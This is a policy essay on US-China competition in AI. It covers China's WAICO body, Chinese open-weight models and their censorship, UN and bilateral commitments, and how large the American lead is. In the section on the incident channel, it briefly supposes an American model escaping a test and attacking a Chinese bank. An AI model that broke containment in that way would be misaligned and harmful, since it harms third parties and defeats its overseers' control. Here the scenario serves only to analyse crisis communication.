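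The purposes and functions in Magliveras's account include no promise to keep supplying anyone. The nearest is the aim of an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment". A Kenyan or Cambodian minister could quote that if a Chinese company withdrew a model, but probably couldn't enforce it. The members clearly want more. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked in Shanghai for broader access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global.

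The agreement says little about the chairperson's powers, and the Council has yet to adopt financial regulations and rules of procedure. Magliveras thinks WAICO might issue binding principles without a further treaty, which could then influence talks at the UN, but this is speculation about a body that had barely begun. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry described China as "taking the lead". If that means China was first, WAICO, whose creation Xi had announced in July, still needed two more ratifications to exist in law. The low threshold makes an early start likely, but Magliveras points out that WAICO could then begin work with three members and no certainty about when the rest would follow.

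### Models that anyone can download

Chinese open-weight models have probably won Beijing more influence than any of its declarations. In the week of Xi's speech, the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model yet at 2.8 trillion parameters, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*. A university in Addis Ababa with the machines to run such a model can download it, train it further on Amharic text and build services on it without asking Beijing for permission. As more people do this, they develop tools and skills suited to Chinese models, and Chinese developers can learn from the improvements that users publish.

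Openness also suits a country short of chips because, as Zweifel-Keegan points out, the users of an open-weight model provide and pay for the computing power. American chip controls have therefore given Chinese developers a reason to release the open models that make them popular abroad. The June order that shut off Anthropic's models also helped Chinese developers. Industry executives told Politico that the order could undercut the American export programme.

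Zweifel-Keegan doubts how much autonomy customers gain, since they may end up tied to Chinese model designs and hardware. The worry about hardware seems overdone for now, because people also run these models on Nvidia chips. Schaefer thinks open models give China a rare opportunity to make other countries depend on its technology, particularly while there is no cheap and open American alternative. That is true of habits and skills, but the dependence is limited because customers keep a working copy of the model and Beijing can withhold only the next one.

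It is unclear whether the next model will be open. Schaefer says Chinese companies may stop publishing their best work because rising training costs mean they need more revenue, and because more capable models are more dangerous to release. Xi's speech endorsed open source, but officials had discussed limits on foreign access with leading developers that month. Arcesati could not tell whether the officials feared dangerous models or leaks of know-how. The difference matters to foreigners because a safety rule would affect only the most capable models, while a rule to protect know-how could cover anything that gave China an advantage.

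### Training places, equipment and standards

Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. He also promised AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training places would come to only about 27 a year for each of the 37 other founding members of WAICO, even if no other country received any. But a course in Shanghai can still matter to a ministry with four people working on AI, because the official who attends may later write the national strategy.

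Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, count more than $22 billion in Chinese digital projects, including telephone networks and urban surveillance systems, across 106 countries since 2017. They consider the bundling of rules with infrastructure the most important channel of Chinese influence. A government with Huawei machines in its data centre and Chinese consultants in its ministry may adopt Chinese-style regulations because that is easiest. This is plausible, and the American export programme relies on a similar mechanism. The $22 billion is less impressive, since Washington's approval of chips for Qatar alone was worth tens of billions.

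China is also trying to write more of the world's technical standards. Wong and Fedasiuk report that in 2025 it filed 505 proposals with the two main international standards organisations, many of them on AI and the internet, and tried to lead the development of 285 standards. These figures don't show how successful the effort has been, and Wong and Fedasiuk mention a debate over whether Chinese delegates are succeeding through the quality of their proposals or merely filing as many as they can. China is working more directly in South-East Asia, where it has announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and is having its own standards translated for use as a reference across the region.

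### Binding rules at home

China's domestic rules affect foreigners in two ways, through the models its companies publish and through other governments that may copy the rules. The 2023 regulation on generative AI requires models for public use to reflect "core socialist values". Besides the tests before release, a technical document called TC260-003 sets out two ways of enforcing this, which Wong and Fedasiuk describe:

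- Before using a source of training data, the developer samples 4,000 items from it. If more than five per cent contain "illegal and negative" information, the developer must drop the source.
- If a user keeps trying to draw out forbidden answers, the developer must suspend that user's service.

The first step has the most effect abroad. A filter on a company's website affects only that website's users, but the choice of training data shapes the parameters, which anyone who downloads the model receives. DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989 and repeat the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. According to Wong and Fedasiuk, the slant persists after researchers strip out the basic filters. The American company Perplexity did retrain DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 to answer such questions and published the result, but most users will never go to that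 trouble.

A second, more speculative way for China to shape the rules is for other governments to copy its own. If they adopted Chinese-style audits of training data and registers of approved models, Chinese products would already comply. An American developer would have to build a special version, suppress answers to legitimate questions or leave the market. Wong and Fedasiuk compare this with Google, which entered China in 2006 with a censored search engine and withdrew in 2010. Their evidence that other countries are copying Chinese rules consists mostly of joint projects and similar language about sovereignty and "high-quality" data. So far, it points more to an opportunity for Beijing than to actual influence over other countries' rules.

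### Two readings of Chinese policy

On one reading, China wants rules that restrain stronger powers, as weaker powers usually have. The United States has denied it the best chips since 2022 and showed in 2026 that it could shut off models overnight. Rules against such conduct would protect China along with everybody else. They would also restrict China little while it trails, which is a reason to believe that it sincerely wants them.

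On the other view, China is seeking leadership while calling it equality. It chose the themes of the founding text, provided the headquarters and is by far the largest supplier among the members. Schaefer sees WAICO as a way to move the Global South onto Chinese technology. Wong and Fedasiuk also think Beijing uses AI governance as a primary tool of statecraft, though they concede that its diplomacy may have been more performance than substance.

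Both can be true of the same government. China's conduct is more informative than its speeches, because a sincere government and a calculating one would give the same speech. This is especially so in fields where China can already withhold something that others need.

The clearest case is rare earths, 17 metals that go into the magnets in electric motors, hard drives and precision machinery. China mines about 70 per cent of the world's supply and refines around 90 per cent. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China's commerce ministry began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets that contain them. The requirement applied to buyers in every country, including those not involved in the dispute. Within weeks, carmakers or their suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States had stopped some production because they could not get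 enough magnets.

In October 2025 the ministry went further, announcing that a company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. Officials would decide case by case on applications involving advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. The method closely resembled the American Foreign Direct Product Rule, which Beijing had long objected to. After Xi and Trump reached a truce, China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April licences.

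Defenders of the first reading can answer that the United States acted first, and that a country under pressure will use its one strong source of leverage. This explains the timing, but not why factories in third countries such as Germany and Japan needed licences. The ministry cited national security, yet nine months later Xi was asking the world to oppose overstretching that concept.

To its credit, China has obeyed an international ruling against it in the field where it was strongest. In 2014 it lost a World Trade Organization case, brought by the United States, the European Union and Japan, over its quotas on rare-earth exports, and in 2015 it abolished the quotas. Its licences of 2025, however, rest on security, a ground that trade law leaves largely to each government's own judgement. Like Washington, Beijing has therefore found a method that courts can hardly reach.

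The content of Chinese models is a weaker test, because Beijing wrote its content rules to control what people in China read, and their effect abroad may be mostly a by-product. A Chinese developer that must satisfy the censors at home will often find it cheaper to build one model than two, like the companies that build one product to satisfy the EU. Still, Xi said in Shanghai that AI should not erode "the uniqueness of cultures of different countries", which is hard to reconcile with a model that gives a student in Nairobi the Chinese government's view of Taiwan. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, offers a harder example. Taiwan is developing a language model from its own government data, its minority languages and the traditional characters that mainland China has replaced. She finds it difficult to imagine Beijing supporting the project, whatever it says about respect for other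 cultures.

The evidence suggests that the Chinese government sincerely objects to other countries' chokepoints and intends to keep its own. Neither it nor the American government has shown much sign of believing in a general principle that the strong should accept restraint, though the Chinese government makes more speeches about equality.

### If China took the lead

Even the more generous reading gives little reason to expect a more generous China. If Beijing wants restraint because it is weak, it will lose that reason when it becomes strong. It would probably go on praising the UN and open source while its companies kept their best models closed and its officials cited security risks to limit foreign access. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group already sees China's positions changing with its standing in AI. She writes in DigiChina that officials treated the safety of the underlying models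 as a distant concern while the country's models lagged, and have paid it more attention now that those models are near the frontier.

If the leadership reading is right, China would use the same advantages more actively. WAICO's work on standards would become a list of conditions for receiving Chinese models, and governments that displeased Beijing over Taiwan would wait longer for the models.

The two readings differ more over how China would act before it leads. A government that mainly wants protection would probably accept a binding duty not to cut off foreign users, as long as the United States accepted it too. A government preparing to lead would probably prefer an organisation with broad aims and few duties, which is what China has built. The founding agreement is some evidence for the second reading, though many new organisations start with vague texts because nobody would sign a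 precise one. Leaders who expect the West to decline, as many in Beijing do, would also hesitate to bind themselves when they think they will soon lead.

WAICO's members have some means of holding a dominant China to its word. In the Council, they could propose a guarantee of access and adopt it over China's objections with two thirds of the votes. But most would hesitate to offend their main supplier, and China could leave on a year's notice, taking the headquarters and most of the technology that the others had joined to get.

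## What the two have accepted at the United Nations and from each other

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to a few things about AI. At the United Nations they allowed the creation of a scientific panel and a forum for discussion, though the United States later opposed both. With each other they have agreed to discuss AI risks, to set up a channel for serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. These commitments have so far required little of either government, and most are worded so loosely that it would be hard to tell whether one had been broken.

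### The UN panel and the vote against it

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution creating two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 experts, who assess the technology's risks, opportunities and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss policy and look for common ground. American diplomats could have demanded a vote on the resolution and opposed it, but chose not to. On the same morning, the United States demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and was the only country to vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

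Six months later, the United States did object. On 12 February 2026, when the Assembly was due to appoint the 40 people whom the secretary-general had recommended to the panel, the American representative asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly voted 117 to two in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia abstained, as did Ukraine, which supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. The other 72 members did not vote.

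The American representative objected "with sovereignty in mind" to the panel and the dialogue, calling them a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition in this century. Iraq's delegate, speaking for a bloc of developing countries and China, had also stressed sovereignty in August, but in support of the panel.

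The objection exaggerates what the panel can do. The panel publishes an annual review of existing research. It cannot make rules or inspect a laboratory, and no government has to act on its findings. The American worry makes more sense if it is about what might come later. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change cannot bind anyone either, but its first report, in 1990, helped lead to the climate convention that governments signed two years later. A government that wants no global rules on AI has some reason to oppose a body whose reports could become the agreed basis for such rules.

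Few of America's allies shared the worry. The European Union welcomed the panel in a statement made also on behalf of Canada, Australia, South Korea and Israel, among others. China's representative asked the panel to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue", a request Beijing makes in most forums. China risked little by supporting the panel, because it has no more power over Chinese developers than over American ones.

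The dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. Its task is to discuss policy and build consensus, so it could not make rules, and no country took on new obligations there. That same month, China was collecting signatures in Shanghai for WAICO, which has a treaty, members and annual contributions.

### Earlier agreements between the two governments

American and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the talks produced no joint statement, project or rules, although both sides called them constructive. Drawing on that meeting, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend that each delegation include both senior officials and genuine technical experts.

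In November of that year Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government put a sentence saying so into its own account of the meeting, which Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, mistakenly calls a signed agreement. The commitment was still fairly clear, because launching a nuclear weapon is a single act that very few people can order, and neither government wanted to leave it to a machine. But neither could check whether the other was keeping to it, and it did not cover the use of AI in the systems that detect missiles and pass on orders. An analysis by Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in those systems unrealistic and recommends that the two countries look for red lines they can both accept.

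### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May led to the present talks. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods and renewed Chinese approval for more than 400 beef facilities, but does not mention AI. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, answering a question, said that the two leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. He gave no date or agenda for the dialogue. Trump may have seen little to gain from advertising safety talks to the farmers and manufacturers the fact sheet was written for, or the White House may have thought the promise too vague to list.

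China had a particular reason to want the talks. Earlier in the spring, Anthropic had given a first version of its Mythos model to a limited group of users. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first took the model for American hype or a pretext for shutting China out. They then worried that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and deny China access to them, while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure remained exposed. China therefore benefits from any agreement on misuse and crisis communication, even one that gives it no access to the model.

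The American interest is similar, since a badly tested Chinese model could also do damage in the United States. Edelman, a participant in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), says that such dialogue takes place in a context of mutual interest, not mutual trust. Mutual interest is enough for an exchange of warnings, which both sides can use without much trust, but it would be a poor basis for an agreement that either side could secretly break to its advantage.

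### Washington, September 2026

The next round had more substance. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported plans for the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office, which Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, was to lead. The two teams discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and this time both governments published what they had agreed.

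The American and Chinese texts are nearly the same. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the same two promises as item seven of eight, but puts the next exchange "in" November. It also refers to AI throughout, although the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (SI).

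Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear how serious an incident would have to be for the channel to be used and what kind of notice each side would give. As of mid-November, public statements had still not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

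Some have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which the American and Soviet governments set up in 1963 with a written memorandum. The memorandum's annex specified the cable route and the teleprinters at each end, while the public text on the AI channel is one sentence long.

The missing definition matters because the most useful warnings are also the most awkward to give. If an American model escaped from a test and started attacking a Chinese bank, a quick message to Beijing would help both countries, since Chinese officials might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. But if an American company found that its unreleased model could break into most telephone networks, a warning would help China repair its network and also tell Chinese officials what the Americans could now do. Under the published wording, Washington could decide that this discovery was not an incident,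 and Beijing could do the same with a Chinese model.

Outsiders can check whether the dialogue meets and perhaps whether the channel exists. They can learn little from silence, which could mean that nothing serious has happened or that one side has kept an incident quiet. The Chinese list also included a promise of a memorandum between the two armed forces on preventing and handling crises, "as soon as possible". The memorandum could be more useful than the AI channel, since soldiers may have to respond to an incident before anyone knows that a model caused it.

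The Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That is a fair reason to value even vague arrangements, since officials who have met and exchanged telephone numbers can reach each other in an emergency that no agreement covers.

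### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent said on American television that the two leaders wanted human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI was not to be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

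The Chinese accounts do not mention this agreement on military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. His proposal is about AI in general and does not mention armed forces. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Only Trump uses that term in the report, while Xi uses the ordinary Chinese expression for AI.

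Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately. Xi's phrase about human control, read broadly, covers military decisions, and the Chinese government had accepted the narrower point about nuclear weapons in 2024. But both governments published the 2024 commitment, so each could quote the other's words. If a Chinese general now bought a fully autonomous system, an American diplomat could cite only Bessent's account of the conversation.

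Bessent's own versions also differ in what they would forbid. A rule about "any military decisions" would apply to a drone choosing between two trucks. A rule about launching a "major military operation" would be met if an officer approved the operation and machines then picked every target. "Involved" is also vague, since it covers an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of forty targets. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. Even with a good definition, compliance would be difficult to check, because a weapon with a human in control can look exactly like one without, and a software update can remove that control.

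According to both Xinhua reports, the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. If the plan is published, it would be the natural place to put the military understanding in writing. The only one of these promises with a date was the AI dialogue's session, due in November, and the reports do not mention whether it was held.

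Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit on Trump's golf course near Miami. The United States has planned since at least the summer to treat that summit largely as a setting for the two leaders, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026). They seem to have left mainly trade for that meeting. Reuters expects them to deal with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

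### Autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human orders. They had been discussing the subject for 13 years. Experts now have two years to write a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement. Russia also resisted binding rules.

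China's position may not restrict much, although it sounds stricter than the American one. In a paper submitted to the Geneva talks in 2018, the Chinese government described the weapons that concerned it as lethal, operating without human intervention, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features, so a ban based on this definition would leave most autonomous weapons legal.

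The conference works by consensus, so Washington, Beijing and Moscow could each have blocked the decision. It was easier for them to let the drafting begin because each can also block the final text. The negotiations will still be a useful test of what Bessent announced. If the American and Chinese governments both believe that no major operation should start without a human decision, their delegates can propose a sentence saying so and defend the same definition of "major". If the delegates do not, other governments will have good reason to doubt that there was much of an agreement.

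### Why these matters and not chips

The United States is ahead in both models and chips, and it gives up very little by keeping the promises it has made to China. A warning takes one message, and the wording is vague enough to let the sender decide when to send it. Keeping humans involved in major operations requires no change as long as generals intend to make those decisions anyway. A 2012 Pentagon directive already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Keeping this promise could become harder if AI-run defences came to react within seconds. The side with the better systems would then lose the most by waiting for an officer, and it would be tempted to read the understanding narrowly.

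If Washington let China buy Nvidia's best processors, they would add to China's computing power as soon as they were installed and for years afterwards, and Washington could not take them back if relations worsened. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one that China could buy under licence. He also argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used for cyberattacks. On this view, selling China better chips would make Americans less safe, and no promise about incidents could make up for that.

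Another drawback of guaranteeing access to American models is that Chinese developers could train their own models on the answers of these stronger ones, a technique called distillation. American companies would be helping their competitors catch up and would have given up the right to cut off access.

Inspectors could count chips and data centres much more easily than they could tell whether an officer had really thought about a target before approving it. If verification were the main obstacle to agreement, the two governments would have agreed on chips first.

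The two countries do bargain over chips and minerals, but without making rules. In the months before the Beijing summit, the United States eased its controls on some chips, including the H200, and China suspended some of its controls on rare earths. Each needed what the other was restricting, and each could still reimpose its own controls. According to Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, the central purpose of the May summit was a lasting promise not to escalate such controls. The leaders did not appear to reach one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* lists AI and export controls among the subjects that the new economic arrangements left "outside the room". Beijing has also been an obstacle, delaying purchases of the H200 because some officials feared that Chinese companies would come to depend on it.

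Specialists disagree about whether to link export controls to the safety talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks, and to limit them to a modest exchange on matters such as cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening its chip controls in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. Triolo warns in the same article that tighter controls, and an American strategy that publicly treats Chinese progress as illicit, will make technical talks harder.

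November's events count somewhat against Triolo's warning. The Commerce Department moved against the renting of chips abroad three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety. But Shenzhen produced no published agreement on AI, so the controls may have done more harm than the polite language suggests. Discussing AI safety separately from chip controls is probably the best way to get an exchange of warnings. It is unlikely to achieve much more, because China has no reason to make concessions for a stricter agreement that doesn't offer what it most wants. Governments also benefit from some dangerous uses of AI, and Werbach doubts that either country will give up using it to find unknown software flaws, recruit agents or disrupt an enemy's systems.

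Lack of control explains the American vote against the UN panel, which would have demanded less of Washington than the incident channel. In talks with China, the United States is one of two parties and can refuse any sentence it dislikes, and in the weapons negotiations it can block the text. It cannot block what the panel's 40 independent experts write. The American government seems willing to accept commitments that demand little and whose meaning it can help decide, and the Chinese government has so far asked it for little more than that.

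Such commitments would be of limited use to the United States if it fell behind. They do not require either country to sell chips or keep a model available to foreign customers. If the most dangerous new models were Chinese, American officials would depend on the incident channel for warnings, and Beijing would decide which incidents were serious enough to report.

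## What a lead in AI consists of and how large it is

Whether the United States is likely to fall behind depends on the kind of lead. A country can have the best model, the most compute, the widest use of AI in its own economy or the most foreign users. In 2026 the United States was ahead in models and far ahead in compute. China was ahead in factory robots and, by one count, in how much developers around the world used its models.

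### The best model

Many of the headlines about the gap between American and Chinese models rely on Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores, much as chess federations turn results into ratings. In March 2026 Anthropic's top model scored 2.7 per cent higher than the best Chinese one. Stanford University's annual AI Index concluded that the gap "has effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026).

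Other figures are larger than Stanford's. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Bloomberg must be using a different scale from Stanford's, so the gap did not necessarily double between March and June. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 per cent in October.

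Percentage leads in Arena scores mean little. The best models score around 1,500, so a lead of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points. Under the Elo formula used in chess, the higher-scoring model would win about 56 per cent of the votes. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the percentage gap would shrink but the odds would stay the same. People who vote on short answers also cannot tell which model would do better at a week of programming.

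A more useful measure of the lead is how many months pass before a Chinese model can do what an American one already does. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines many tests into a single capability index. Every leading model on that index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. Epoch AI separately found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this is also a rough guide to the Chinese gap.

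Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model that prompted Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena's general text list and cost 40 per cent less. But Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 as its flagship in June, so the result suggests that China still lags, though not by much. A fair estimate of the American lead in 2026 is four to eight months, with a smaller gap in everyday writing and a larger one in cyber work, where British and American testers found Kimi K3 well behind. Public rankings also leave out models that companies have not released.

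### Compute

The American lead in compute is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and estimates of domestic production to calculate that 72 per cent of the AI compute built since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) gives almost the same shares for the compute that each country's companies control.

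The Chinese share is uncertain for two reasons. First, when chips are counted by location, one in a Malaysian data centre is counted as Malaysian even if a Chinese company rents it. Second, customs records do not accurately count smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

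China's own chips will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei's is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to a chip fast enough to keep it busy. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as Chinese suppliers made for it that year, it would reach only about 11 per cent.

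Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* nevertheless assumes that China's share of world compute will rise from around 11 per cent to 15 per cent by 2031. If Epoch AI is right about Huawei, that would probably require China to keep getting many foreign chips.

The American advantage depends on Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A war or blockade there would hurt both countries, but Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States. Electricity is a weakness only for the United States, and JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a widening gap in China's favour.

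### Use across the economy

No measure of AI use across the economy is as good as the count of chips. The firmest figure is China's share of the world's industrial robot installations, which was 54 per cent in 2024, according to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. Many factory robots repeat fixed movements and use no AI, so the figure is better evidence of how readily Chinese factories automate than of how much AI they use. However, a factory that already has robots, sensors and technicians can add AI more easily than one without them.

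According to JPMorganChase, Washington is betting that the most capable models will bring a decisive advantage, while Beijing is betting that cheap models in wide use, especially in physical industry, will matter more. Economists cannot yet see gains from either bet. JPMorganChase finds that the productivity gains meant to justify American investment have not yet appeared across the whole economy. China may well be ahead in factories and the United States in offices, but the available figures are not enough to determine which country uses AI more.

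### Foreign adoption

The best evidence for Chinese success abroad comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many companies' models. In the week to 6 September 2026, Chinese models on OpenRouter processed more tokens (words and parts of words) than American ones for the 19th week in a row, and four of the five most used models were Chinese. These figures appear in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

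OpenRouter's figures are incomplete because they exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and those that run a downloaded Chinese model on their own machines. Token counts also don't reflect price. Use of the top model, from Tencent, had risen 379 per cent in a week, which looks more like the effect of a product launch than sustained use. American firms lead in revenue, however. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

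Chinese models are evidently popular with cost-conscious developers, including Americans. According to Chen and Li, nearly 200 American start-ups have asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. These users may be worth more to Beijing in rule-making than the small sums they pay, because they build products around Chinese models and would object to rules that shut those models out.

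### Does spreading a technology matter more than inventing it?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks a lead in using AI across the economy matters most in the long run. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues against an older theory, associated with George Modelski and William Thompson, that a country rises by dominating new industries early and profiting while it has them to itself.

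General-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing can improve work in almost every industry, but Ding argues that they take decades to raise productivity, because firms have to reorganise around them and train their staff. Other countries learn about the invention in that time, so the country that uses it in the most industries gains the most. To do this, a country needs many competent engineers, and schools and professional bodies that train them to common standards, more than it needs a few brilliant laboratories.

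His strongest case is the rise of the United States between about 1870 and 1914, which is a good test because the two theories predict different winners. Germany led in chemistry, and by 1913 its companies made more than four fifths of the world's synthetic dyes, then an advanced product. On the older theory, Germany should have pulled ahead, but the United States became the most productive large economy. American manufacturers had adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts in one trade after another, from sewing machines to bicycles to cars, and American colleges trained many mechanical engineers.

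It has other explanations, though. In 1990 the economic historian Gavin Wright found that American manufactured exports in this period depended heavily on cheap and abundant minerals. The country also had a huge home market. There have been only a few industrial revolutions, so it is very hard to separate the effect of engineering schools from that of iron ore. Defenders of the older theory can also argue that invention and use are not really rivals, since early profits pay for the next invention.

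Ding's theory is also about economic power, and a country can be rich without controlling its supplies. If every Brazilian factory ran on American models, Brazil would gain a great deal, but Washington could still switch the models off. His theory therefore needs to be combined with Farrell and Newman's work on chokepoints to explain who makes the rules. AI may also spread much faster than electricity did, leaving less time for the slow advantages he describes to take effect.

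The theory does not clearly favour China. In an earlier article, Ding found that China ranked much lower for spreading technology than for inventing it, and he thought the United States was better placed to spread AI. JPMorganChase's account of Beijing's strategy suggests that Chinese leaders recognise the importance of the problem, but a plan to spread AI does not ensure that thousands of small firms will use it.

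### How followers catch up

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the Americans with about a seventh of the compute, and they could not have done so if each had to discover everything alone. Developers that are behind can use published research to adopt methods that worked without trying the ones that failed, and they can improve on open-weight models instead of starting from scratch. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) notes that this exchange runs in both directions, with prominent American developers now building products on Chinese open models.

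More efficient methods help whoever has less compute. According to Stanford HAI (2026), the open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, because its developers chose and cleaned their training data more carefully. The Chinese company Z.ai says that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. Analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also attribute Chinese progress partly to efficiency.

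Followers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by renting them abroad, as Chinese companies did on a large scale until the American rule of November 2026.

Distillation lets a follower use the leader's models directly, by training its own model on their best answers. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen further on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. The paper is one of more than 300 Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can reuse it as often as it likes.

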